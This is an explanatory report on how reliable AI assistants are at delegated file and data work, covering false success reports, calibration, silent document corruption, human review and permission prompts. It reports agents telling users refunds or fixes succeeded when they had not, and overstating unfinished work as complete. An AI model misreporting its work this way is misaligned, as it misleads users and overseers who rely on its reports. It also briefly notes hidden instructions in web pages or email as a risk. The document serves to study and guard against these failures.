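Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied agents that reported success when the system they were working on showed otherwise. One set of 9,876 runs simulated customer service. In a typical failure, an airline's agent told a customer that a refund had gone through although the database had no record of it. False reports of success made up 45% of the failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom tasks.

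In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could check the result independently, which might explain the low figure. But the tasks also differ in other ways, and Advani notes that establishing the cause would require more settings of this kind.

These percentages are shares of failed runs, but the landlord doesn't know which runs failed. She sees a report of success and needs to know how often such reports are wrong. If every successful run also reported success, about 7% of the success reports in the customer-service data were false (616 of 8,762). The figure was 11% to 12% for airline and retail tasks. These rates are much lower than 45%, but still high for someone who plans to rely on the report without checking it.

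Advani's other data set is closer to personal work. It comes from AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated email, calendar, payment and shopping apps, in which the agent records "success" or "fail" at the end. Agents recorded "success" in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs that had a recorded result. This high rate is weak evidence about current assistants because the models (GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder) were all well behind today's, and the analysis left out 3,120 runs in which the agent stopped without recording anything.

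Programming assistants can also report success after too narrow a test. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classifies false claims in coding agents' reports. Of these, 235 (69.3%) overstated what the work had achieved, including 110 that presented unfinished work as complete. Another 56 treated an intermediate result as proof that the whole thing worked. One agent told its user that a program "should start normally" after a test that had not run the program's actual services.

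An assistant could do the same with the landlord's receipts by testing a renaming script on ten of them and then reporting that all 600 have the right names. The counts can't be used to calculate a rate of false claims because they cover only claims already identified as false.

### Confidence and accuracy

Calibration is how closely an assistant's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it gives 100 answers with 80% confidence in each, about 80 should be correct. Measuring this requires many answers with known solutions, grouped by stated confidence. The landlord doesn't have such a set, so she can't tell from her own files whether answers marked "I'm fairly sure" are right 60% or 95% of the time.

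The success marks in AppWorld are a crude, two-level form of stated confidence, and the older models used the lower level too rarely. Tambi and colleagues provide a related measure for newer models. When Gemini 4 Argon gave a number, it was right 83% of the time, compared with 69% for Claude Opus 5.5. This gap does not establish that Argon withheld answers when it was unsure, because more than a quarter of its attempts ran into the 30-minute limit. Neither agent had to state how confident it was.

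The EBU found that the four news assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions (0.5%). One BBC evaluator complained that Gemini had filled a gap with explanation when the right answer was "we don't know". A low refusal rate is fine for easy questions, but these assistants also gave answers with serious problems instead of refusing.

### Why a model might guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes part of this overconfidence to the way tests score answers. This resembles the earlier point about assistants that guess instead of asking, but it applies to any answer the model is unsure of.

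If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise, a model's expected score for answering is the probability it assigns to being right. "I don't know" always scores zero, so guessing never lowers the expected score.

Now suppose that a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. The expected score becomes

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. Answering pays only if the model's confidence exceeds the threshold. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2 for this case, but its own formula gives 3.)

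| Confidence in the answer | No penalty | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Suppose the landlord's assistant is 60% sure of a blurred amount on a receipt. It should give the figure if she wants a rough idea of her costs and an error would do little harm. If the figure is going into a tax return, a threshold of 90% makes more sense, so the assistant should tell her that it can't read the amount.

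Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth might give partial credit. They propose that test instructions state how confident a model should be before answering and the penalty for a wrong answer. Testers could then compare a model's error rates at different confidence thresholds to see whether it declines to answer when it should. TreasuryQA Bench still uses the kind of scoring they criticise, giving a reply with no figure the same score as a wrong one.

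The paper also argues that some errors arise before any such testing, when a model first learns from large amounts of text. Facts such as birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The amount of a tenant's deposit also follows no pattern and probably appears nowhere in the training text, so a model that answers without opening the agreement is guessing. This part of the theory explains less about errors made once the agreement is open, because the model can then read the figure instead of recalling it.

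### Objections to the scoring argument

The algebra is sound, but it shows only what a model should do to maximise its score. Kalai and colleagues did not train one model with the penalty and another without it to test whether such scoring caused today's models to guess. Companies may also use different rewards in training from those in public benchmarks.

Scoring alone does not easily explain the results of Peters and Chin-Yee. Developers report many of the same benchmarks, yet Llama 3.3 and ChatGPT-4o broadened conclusions far more often than the Claude models did, so other differences in training probably matter too. Leaving "probably" out of a summary is also not much like guessing, because the surveyor's uncertainty is on the page and the model only has to copy it.

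A penalty for wrong answers helps only if the model has low confidence in those answers. In TreasuryQA Bench, there were 72 cases in which an agent gave the same wrong number on all three attempts at a question. Some of these may have been repeated best guesses, but others were probably confident misreadings. A model that is 95% confident that a faint 8 is a 6 will answer even under a nine-point penalty.

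Another objection concerns what counts as an error. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala defines truth only by the documents. A statement is a fact if it belongs to the collection the training text comes from, and a hallucination otherwise. By that definition, a correct total of twelve insurance payments would be a hallucination if no document stated it. The objection does not affect the algebra above, because the 2025 paper separates valid statements from errors and its scoring argument needs only a grader who can tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

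Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of an error excludes cases that depend on something the user left unsaid. The landlord's calendar-year total is an example, since it correctly answers the question she typed but is wrong for her accountant. The scoring argument therefore doesn't cover misread goals.

It also doesn't directly explain false reports of work. An agent that claims to have read six notes after opening four has no need to guess, because it can check the log of its own actions. Smyth and colleagues cite research suggesting that training can reward appearing to succeed over being honest. If so, the incentives are similar, but a penalty for wrong answers would not remove them unless the grader also checked the log.

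## Experiments with repeated document editing

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures silent corruption by having models make an edit and then undo it. A model that does both perfectly ends up with the original document, so the result can be checked against the original. After 20 instructions, the three best models had lost about a quarter of the content on average.

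### Splitting a ledger and merging it back

Microsoft Research released the DELEGATE-52 benchmark in April 2026. One of the documents it uses for round-trip edits is the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation.

1. The model receives the ledger and an instruction to split it into separate files by expense category.
2. In a new session, with no record of the first, the model receives those files and an instruction to merge them into one ledger in date order.
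3. A program converts the original ledger and the merged one into structured data and scores how similar they are, from 0% to 100%.

The next round trip starts from the merged ledger, with any errors it contains, and applies a different edit, such as converting the amounts to euros and back. Ten round trips make 20 interactions.

The benchmark has 310 sets of documents and tasks from 52 fields, including programming, crystallography, recipes and calendars. The documents are real and come from the internet. Each is 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) long, equivalent to roughly 1,500 to 3,750 words of ordinary English.

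Comparing the raw text would give misleading scores. Reordering a recipe's ingredients doesn't change the recipe, while changing 200 g of butter to 800 g alters a single character and ruins the dish. So the researchers wrote a parser, a program that extracts the meaningful parts, for each type of document. For recipes, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40% of the score and the tips for 20%. Writing 0.2 kg instead of 200 g does not lower the score.

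The experiments also tested whether a language model could compare the documents. On pairs of similar length, GPT-5.4's ratings correlated only 0.47 with the parsers' scores, and model judges tended to rate damaged documents too highly. If the parsers are right, asking a second assistant whether two versions match is a weak test.

### How much survives 20 interactions

Laban and colleagues tested 19 models. The table shows how much of the original content six of them preserved, and how many of their runs lost at least 10 points in a single round trip.

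| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a loss of 10 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 55.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7% | 74.4% | 66.1% | 60.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.2% | 74.9% | 66.0% | 53.2% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% | 96.4% |

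The researchers call a model ready for a field if it keeps at least 98% after 20 interactions. Python programming is the only field where most models (17 of 19) reached that level. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached it in 11 of the 52 fields.

The fields closest to household files were among the harder ones. In single round trips, GPT-5.2 averaged 97.3% on science and engineering documents, 91.5% on structured records and 89.9% on everyday documents. Repetitive, highly structured files tended to survive better than prose, but the association was modest.

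An assistant that edits a document well at first may still damage it later. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 had kept 91.5% and 91.1% of the content after two interactions, but only 48.3% and 64.1% after 20. Models also lose more when the edits vary. GPT-5.4 kept 87.1% after repeating the same edit and its inverse ten times, compared with 66.9% after a mixture of edits on the same documents. Someone who has an assistant add one receipt a week to a spreadsheet therefore risks less than someone who keeps asking it to reorganise the whole sheet.

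### Why the average misleads

Claude Opus 4.6's final score of 73.1% is equivalent to keeping about 98.4% of the document at each of 20 interactions (0.9844^20 ≈ 0.73), but the losses were not spread evenly. About half of the Opus runs included at least one round trip that lost 10 points or more, and these losses made up 86% of all the damage.

The published averages imply that the affected half lost about 54 points per run in these large drops. In the other half, the smaller losses can't have averaged more than about 9 points. So 73% describes neither group well, and a user is more likely to end up with a nearly intact document or a badly damaged one.

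Large losses occurred as early as the first round trip, in 13.7% of Opus runs and 6.5% of Gemini 3.1 Pro runs. Even among Opus runs with no large loss in the first ten interactions, about 16% had one in the next ten.

Some of the sudden drops may exaggerate the damage, because a misplaced bracket can stop a parser from reading a section whose content is otherwise correct. The researchers looked for such cases and made the parsers more tolerant, but they acknowledge some scoring errors probably remain.

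### Deleted and altered content

Laban and colleagues counted the elements in each document, such as ledger entries or recipe steps, before and after editing, so that they could tell deleted content from altered content.

- coverage = elements in the returned document ÷ elements in the original, up to a maximum of 1
- loss from deletion = 1 − coverage
- loss from alteration = coverage − similarity score

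Suppose a ledger of 100 entries has 95 entries left after editing and scores 80%. Coverage is 95%, so deleted entries account for 5 points of the loss and altered entries for the other 15.

Deletion caused 70% to 73% of the damage by the weak models GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22% to 27% of the damage by Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The count misses some deletions, because when a model drops one entry and invents another, the total stays the same and the error is recorded as an alteration. When the researchers labelled individual failures in a separate analysis, the models differed less, with deletion's share ranging from 28% for Opus to 43% for GPT-4o and GPT-5 Chat.

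Stronger models do less damage overall, but a larger share of the damage they do is hard to notice. The landlord might notice that her cost sheet has shrunk from 100 lines to 95, but she is less likely to notice an altered repair bill, because the number of lines stays the same.

### Length, irrelevant files and tools

The researchers tested GPT-5.4 on shorter and longer versions of five documents, including a ledger and a calendar. After two interactions, it had kept 97.3% of the content in the 1,000-token versions and 90.1% in the 10,000-token versions. After 20 interactions, it had kept 91.4% and 59.9%. The gap grew from about 7 percentage points to more than 31 because each new edit started from a document that already contained errors. A ledger with a few hundred entries can easily reach 10,000 tokens.

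In the standard test, the model also received 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related but irrelevant files. For the Hack Club ledger, these included a chart of accounts and the reimbursement policy. The researchers repeated the test twice, once without these files and once with the files and a set of tools the model could use. The table shows how much content was left after 20 interactions.

| Model | Standard test | Irrelevant files removed | Tools added |
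|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71.5% | 77.8% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.1% | 74.5% | 63.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.5% | 67.0% | 52.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.5% | 52.3% | 40.4% |

After the first round trip, removing the irrelevant files had raised GPT-5.4's score by only 0.4 points and slightly lowered GPT-4.1's. The benefit appeared over repeated edits, and by the end all four models scored higher without the files. Laban and colleagues connect this to earlier findings that irrelevant material distracts models. *LEDGER* (2026), which concerns assistants that edit long documents, makes a similar argument about the document itself. Giving a model the whole document for every edit can distract it from the part that matters, while giving it only a part can leave the rest inconsistent with the change.

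The results with tools are more surprising, since a program can change one line and leave the others alone. Laban and colleagues offer two explanations. Using tools gave the models two to five times as much text to process, and models do worse with long inputs. The tasks also required reading and judgement, so a short program could rarely do the whole job.

The choice of tools probably also mattered. The models could read, write or delete a file, run Python code, and signal that they had finished. They had no dedicated command for replacing one passage inside a file, though they could do so through Python. GPT-5.4 made 45% of its edits with code alone and 49% with the file-writing tool alone. With that tool, the model has to reproduce every line, including the ones that should stay the same, so any of them can change. Irrelevant files probably didn't cause the drop, because with tools the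 model saw only their names unless it opened them, and GPT-5.4 opened 16%.

### Objections to the test

Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, by the same research group, responds to discussion of the paper. It describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test with limited human intervention between steps, and cautions that the simple harness doesn't represent products built for particular kinds of work. It says such products can reduce the damage by checking their own results. That is plausible, but the note gives no measurements of the reduction, and Microsoft sells assistants of this kind. Laban also told IT Brew, in *What does that mean for the IT pros building agents?*, that the scores don't reflect business outcomes or user satisfaction.

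A more basic objection is that people rarely ask an assistant to undo its work. The score covers a whole round trip, so it can't show whether the edit or its inverse caused an error. If both did equal damage and the losses multiplied, ten edits without the inverses would leave Opus with about 85% of the content (the square root of 0.731), instead of 73%. The even split is an assumption, and the inverse may often be harder than the edit.

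Round trips can also hide errors. If the model puts a train fare in the file for office supplies but copies the entry correctly, merging the files by date could restore the ledger and get a perfect score, even though the split files the user wanted would be wrong. In about 17% of the steps that the researchers reviewed with a language model, models carried out only part of the instruction. A partial edit is usually easier to reverse, so the scores may overstate how well models do the full task.

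The edits are also more demanding than most household requests. Splitting, merging and classifying affect the whole document, and GPT-5.2 did somewhat worse on tasks that involved them than on tasks with local text changes. Correcting a phone number in a letter should be safer. The researchers didn't test people on the same tasks, so we can't tell from the scores whether an assistant damages a ledger more than a person would.

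Nobody appears to have published a re-run of DELEGATE-52 with newer models. Scores rose from 14.7% for GPT-4o to 71.5% for GPT-5.4, versions released 16 months apart, so today's models would probably do better.

### Single edits by newer assistants

Other tests check a single forward edit against a list of what should change and what should stay the same, so they don't depend on an inverse edit. In *The Last Mile Is the File*, Wu and Wu (2026) tested the assistants WorkBuddy, Doubao and OpenAI's Codex (model listed as gpt-6-sol) on 170 such tasks with spreadsheets, presentations and documents. They froze the results on 26 September 2026.

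Codex made the requested change correctly in all 50 easy tasks but passed only 42, because in the other eight a hidden worksheet had become visible. The workbooks may still have been usable despite this repeated side effect. Codex made every requested change in 49 of the 70 medium tasks, but five of those 49 (10%) failed the checks on content that should have stayed the same. WorkBuddy made every requested change in 45 medium tasks, and eight of those (18%) failed the same checks.

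These are the most useful figures here for someone who has confirmed that the requested change is right but hasn't checked the rest of the file. They are still uncertain because the checks can reject harmless differences in wording or format, no independent reviewer has assessed the results, and the researchers did not apply the same retry rules to all three products.

None of the assistants passed any of the 50 hard tasks, each of which involved a linked spreadsheet, presentation and document. They failed partly because they made unrequested changes, but also because none of the files the researchers scored contained every requested change.

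Some of WorkBuddy's errors would be easy to miss. In one case it reportedly replaced a formula for an average with its current value, which looks right until someone changes the underlying figures. In another it updated a payment deadline correctly but dropped the condition that the invoice must be compliant.

*DocOps* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) supports Microsoft's caution about its simple harness. It tested models on 210 tasks with synthetic office files and PDFs, and checked whether they made the requested changes and preserved specified content. GPT-5.5 passed 67.1% of the tasks in Codex with added instructions for handling documents, but only 13.8% with a fixed set of document commands. A better harness clearly helps, but even the best combination of model and harness failed almost a third of the tasks. Some of those failures involved broken formulas or damaged tables, while others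 were incomplete work.

*WordEval* (2026) tested eight systems on edits in Microsoft Word, and even the strongest scored lower when a task combined several edits. The test documents were artificial, so the scores don't predict accuracy on ordinary letters or contracts.

One proposed remedy is to stop the model from changing text unrelated to the edit. *PatchWrite* (2026) describes a system for scientific manuscripts that confines each change to a small range of lines, runs automatic checks and restores the last good version if a check fails. In a stress test with prepared edits and faults, the system preserved the rest of the manuscript every time, while the comparison method never did. The test used short articles and did not compare several models making their own edits. For a household spreadsheet, the limit on lines would probably provide most of the protection, because checking that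 the file opens and the sums add up would not catch a wrong figure for a repair bill.

### Damage outside the edited passage

People naturally check an edit by looking at the passage they asked the assistant to change. In Wu and Wu's easy tasks, all 50 of Codex's files would have passed that check, including the eight with the exposed worksheet. A task in a benchmark can also pass despite unwanted changes elsewhere in the document. *WordInferBench* (2026), another test of Word editing, counts a task as passed when the requested changes are correct and scores the rest of the document separately.

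Suppose the landlord's sheet has 100 lines besides the insurance total. If she checks only the total, she won't find an error in the other 100. If she also compares ten random lines with an earlier copy, her chance of finding a problem depends on how many lines the assistant has changed.

| Altered lines out of 100 | Chance that ten random lines include at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 42% |
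| 30 | 98% |

A quick random check would therefore catch most of the large losses seen in DELEGATE-52 if the damage was spread through the sheet, but it would usually miss a single changed repair bill.

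## What people notice when they review an assistant's work

Comparing a file with an earlier copy can reveal an altered repair bill, but on a personal computer it is usually up to the user to make the comparison. Her review is often the last chance to catch a wrong figure before it reaches the accountant. Evidence about how people review comes from surveys of what they say they check, experiments that test which planted errors they find, and companies' logs of what they click.

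### Judging an answer by how it reads

"You paid £1,260" and "You paid £1,176" read equally smoothly, but the first total comes from the landlord's bank statements and the second from a quote she never accepted. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people can tell right answers from wrong ones by reading them.

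In the first experiment, 122 people each saw 40 exam or trivia questions with an answer and explanation from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. They gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The probabilities that the models assigned internally to their answers were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. The explanations therefore left people without much of the information about likely errors that those probabilities contained.

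In a second experiment, with 179 other people, the explanations varied in length and in how sure they sounded. Longer explanations raised people's confidence in the answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Phrases such as "I am not sure" lowered their confidence. When the researchers kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates of whether the model was right became more accurate, but their own answers to the questions did not.

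These models are old, and the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. But most participants, like the landlord, didn't know enough to judge the answers on their own.

### What people say about checking

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 uses of AI in their jobs. According to Campus Technology's *Study* (2025), workers with more confidence in AI reported thinking less critically about its output, while those with more confidence in their own skills reported thinking more critically. This doesn't show that trust makes people careless, because they may trust AI most on easy tasks, which need less thought.

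Most people say they check AI output for mistakes. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a US survey that Google and the Ad Council Research Institute ran in May 2025. Of 890 usable answers to a question about checking, 75% described checking at least sometimes and 13% always. A quarter mentioned comparing the output with other sources.

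About 11% said they check when something looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. They would notice an insurance total of £12,600 but miss the calendar-year total, which is wrong by only £30. Others skip checking because they use AI to save time, and one respondent wrote that having to check "seems to defeat the purpose of AI".

### Planted errors in an agent's work

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks and a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained an error that the supplied tests did not catch. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that these tests covered only basic functions.

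Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent errors for which the study had results. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the error, they rated their confidence in the finished work four or five out of five. The table shows how far they got in checking the work.

| What the participant did | Tasks out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
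| Produced evidence that exposed the error | 35 |
| Recognised the error from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Two more participants fixed the error by inspecting and editing the code directly.

Both the survey and the experiment show that people check an assistant's work, but the experiment also shows that a check often can't find the error. In one task, the agent wrote a program to total a member's charges, but its code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work might not reveal this error. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

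Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the error, so these averages don't show that five more minutes of checking would have been enough to catch it. Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better indicator of whether they had caught the error than their confidence was. These ratings averaged 4.1 for errors they caught and 3.5 for those they missed.

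Beginners fixed 17% of the silent errors and advanced programmers fixed 57%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Success rates also ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so 39% is not a general rate for human reviewers.

Seeing a failure may make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came directly after a task with an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when there was a correct task in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call this result suggestive, since only six people had a correct task in between. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) found in an experiment with 577 people that those who saw more errors in AI-made diagrams used the AI less. People who don't notice an assistant's errors don't have this reason to use it less.

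Reviewers can miss an assistant's mistakes even with the source in front of them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI. The suggestions were right for the first ten images and wrong for 12 of the next 40. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

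### Reviewing the steps as well as the answer

Some assistants show a record of their steps so the user can see where an answer came from. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of such records, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system that browses the web.

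In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent had estimated a youth price that it couldn't find. Three participants noticed, but none of them worked out the correct saving. On another task, the record listed three items added to a food order when the basket held only two, and the participant believed the record.

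The second study compared three ways of summarising the steps. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's actions, and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the summaries, so some of the gap may reflect how hard the tasks were. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the process had looked reasonable. In the landlord's case, a record such as "found the bank statements, extracted the payments, added them up" would look just as reasonable if the assistant had used statements from the wrong twelve months.

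For the third study, the researchers added requirements, assumptions and links to the ordinary record. Half of the answers in the test were wrong, and participants' overall accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the gain came entirely from no longer rejecting correct ones. The new display helped people find errors faster, in about 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7, up from 3.6. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because the study had only 12 participants.

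### The cost of checking

Many participants in that third study checked the answer by doing the task themselves in a browser. This can be a good check, but it uses up the time the assistant was supposed to save.

Suppose the landlord would need 20 minutes to add up her insurance payments from the statements. Asking the assistant takes two minutes and confirming every payment takes 15, so she saves three minutes if she checks the result and 18 if she doesn't. The check will seem like wasted effort if the result is correct or if it contains an error she doesn't notice.

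A partial check takes less work, but its value depends on which parts the reviewer checks. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with a language model as the reviewer. The model checked drafts containing a wrong figure and could look up a limited number of lines in company accounts.

| Lookups allowed | Wrong figures caught |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 32% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 9 | 100% |

A single random lookup would have found the faulty line about 15% of the time, so the model chose its first lookup fairly well. Each additional lookup caught roughly another 8% or 9% of the errors. There were only 25 drafts at each level, and the reviewer wasn't human. In a related test, the model corrected the figure every time it looked up a line that exposed the error, whereas the programmers in the earlier experiment sometimes saw the evidence and misread it.

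### Approving requests one at a time

With permission prompts, users review an action before the assistant takes it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming assistant approve 97% of these prompts. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93%.

Neither rate alone proves approval fatigue, but users do object more often to plans. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, perhaps because a plan describes the whole job in ordinary language while a prompt may show a single command.

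In one experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue may explain the decline, but roughly five out of six testers approved the command even near the start. They were working in a test environment, so they had less to lose than someone whose own photos were at stake.

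Even careful reading would not have saved Davidov's family photos, since the deletion he approved covered only temporary Office files.

Many users turn permission prompts off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permissions, and 62% of users have used that mode or told the assistant to stop asking about shell commands. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, another Anthropic study found that new users automatically approve every action in about 20% of sessions. *Measuring agent autonomy*, jc-aiwiki's summary of that study, puts the figure above 40% for users with at least 750 sessions.

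Greater trust is only one possible reason. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, reprinted in The Greek Courier, 2026) notes that the default settings required approval for each action, so some users may have just been changing the settings to suit their preferences. Experienced users also interrupted the assistant more often, about 9% compared with 5% for newer users. They may have stopped approving each step and instead watched the work and stepped in.

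These usage figures don't measure how often people lost files or received wrong results. Anthropic's closest evidence is a comparison of sessions that its safety system had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model judged that 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the sessions in auto mode, which replaces most approval prompts with an automated check. Because the sample included only flagged sessions, and users could choose their mode, neither figure is a rate for ordinary use.

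Anthropic also has an interest in the comparison. It published the figures to support making auto mode the default, and it promotes the mode by reporting that business users who adopt it submit about 25% more code changes. In its earlier article, Anthropic was more cautious and warned that the automated check could not replace careful human review when the stakes are high.

### When human review helps

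People can improve an assistant's work considerably. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite several studies in which systems that involved people outperformed fully autonomous ones. In Workspace-Bench, human experts who could use agents met 80.7% of the criteria, well above the best agent working alone.

In some medical examples, review removed most of the serious errors. *For the record*, a review of AI-assisted clinical notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an AI-drafted note described a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors who worked from the draft removed the passage, and the least experienced doctor left it in.

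These reviewers were trained in the subject and were editing the kind of document they write themselves. In one simulation, doctors spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each note. *For the record* also warns that omissions are particularly hard to spot because the reviewer has to notice that something is missing. The landlord would face that problem if her total left out September.

A review of 106 experiments, cited by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, found that people and AIs working together did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. A likely reason is that people sometimes accept the AI's mistakes or override its correct answers.

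The good results come from people who could edit, investigate or redo the work, so they provide little evidence about how well a quick look at the finished output works. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes an experiment by Wang and Wang in which the human reviewer saw only a coding agent's visible output. No task fully succeeded, because different faults in the code could produce the same visible result and the feedback couldn't identify which one was responsible. The landlord has the same difficulty with a total that looks too low. It might be missing a month, cover the wrong year or come from the wrong insurer, and she can't tell which from the number alone.

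## Simple checks and the evidence for them

A list of the files behind the £1,176 total would show the landlord a quote where she expected bank statements, a mistake she couldn't see from the total alone. So how useful a check is depends a good deal on when she makes it. The checks here follow the order of the work, from before the assistant opens anything to just before someone relies on the result.

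The evidence for these checks is uneven. Researchers have tested some of them, or similar ones, by comparing work done with and without the check. Reported losses support others, because the check would probably have prevented the loss or made it reversible. The rest are reasonable given how the failures happen, but no other evidence supports them. The times in the table are rough estimates for a job the size of the insurance total.

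| Check | Failure it mainly catches | Time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back up the files | Lost or damaged files | 10 minutes, once | Incidents |
| Give the assistant copies | Damage to originals | 2 minutes | Incidents |
| Have it restate the goal | Misread goal | 1 minute | Partly tested |
| List the files chosen and rejected | Wrong file selection | 2 minutes | Reasonable |
| List and count files before deletion | Wrong file selection in a destructive action | 2 minutes | Incidents |
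| Move files instead of deleting them | Mistaken deletion | 1 minute | Incidents |
| Open the passage behind a claim | Unsupported statement, dropped qualification | 1 minute per claim | Partly tested |
| Recompute the total another way | Missing or misread figures | 3 minutes | Reasonable |
| Ask what it did not find or read | Overconfident summary | 1 minute | Reasonable, but weak alone |
| Compare the file with an earlier copy | Silent corruption | 5 minutes | Partly tested |

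### Before the assistant starts

Backups make most damage to files repairable, though they don't prevent it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of programming assistants misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Among the reports that made clear whether the owner could recover, the loss was at least partly permanent in 40%, recovery took substantial effort in 29%, and recovery was easy in 31%. Permanent losses are probably over-represented, because people who restore a file quickly seldom write about it.

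The simplest backup is a copy of the folder on an external drive. The landlord should open one file from the copy to make sure it works, then unplug the drive, because an assistant can damage any backup it can reach. The script that followed the junctions, for example, also destroyed the project's Git history. Version history in a service such as Dropbox, which restored Baude's lecture notes, takes less effort, but some services keep old versions for only a month or so. In 10% of the reports that covered the point, the user discovered the harm late. The landlord might not notice an altered repair bill until the next tax return.

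Keeping the assistant away from the originals is safer still. OpenAI's assistant for longer tasks cannot directly access files on a computer when someone uses it on the web or a phone, according to the company's *ChatGPT Work and Codex*. It works from the files the user adds. If the landlord uploads her bank statements there, the assistant cannot reach the originals, but she has to pick the files herself, which is part of the job she wanted to hand over, and the documents go to the company's servers. For a job that involves a whole folder, she can copy the folder and connect only the copy.

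The developers give similar advice. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* recommends a dedicated working folder and backups of important files, and OpenAI advises users to grant access only to the files a task needs. Anthropic also advises against giving Claude access to financial documents, as does Dartmouth College's *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices*. Taken literally, this advice would rule out the insurance job. Anthropic's main worry is that hostile instructions hidden in a web page or email could lead the assistant to misuse what it can read. A workable compromise is to connect only the statements and leave web and email access off for that session.

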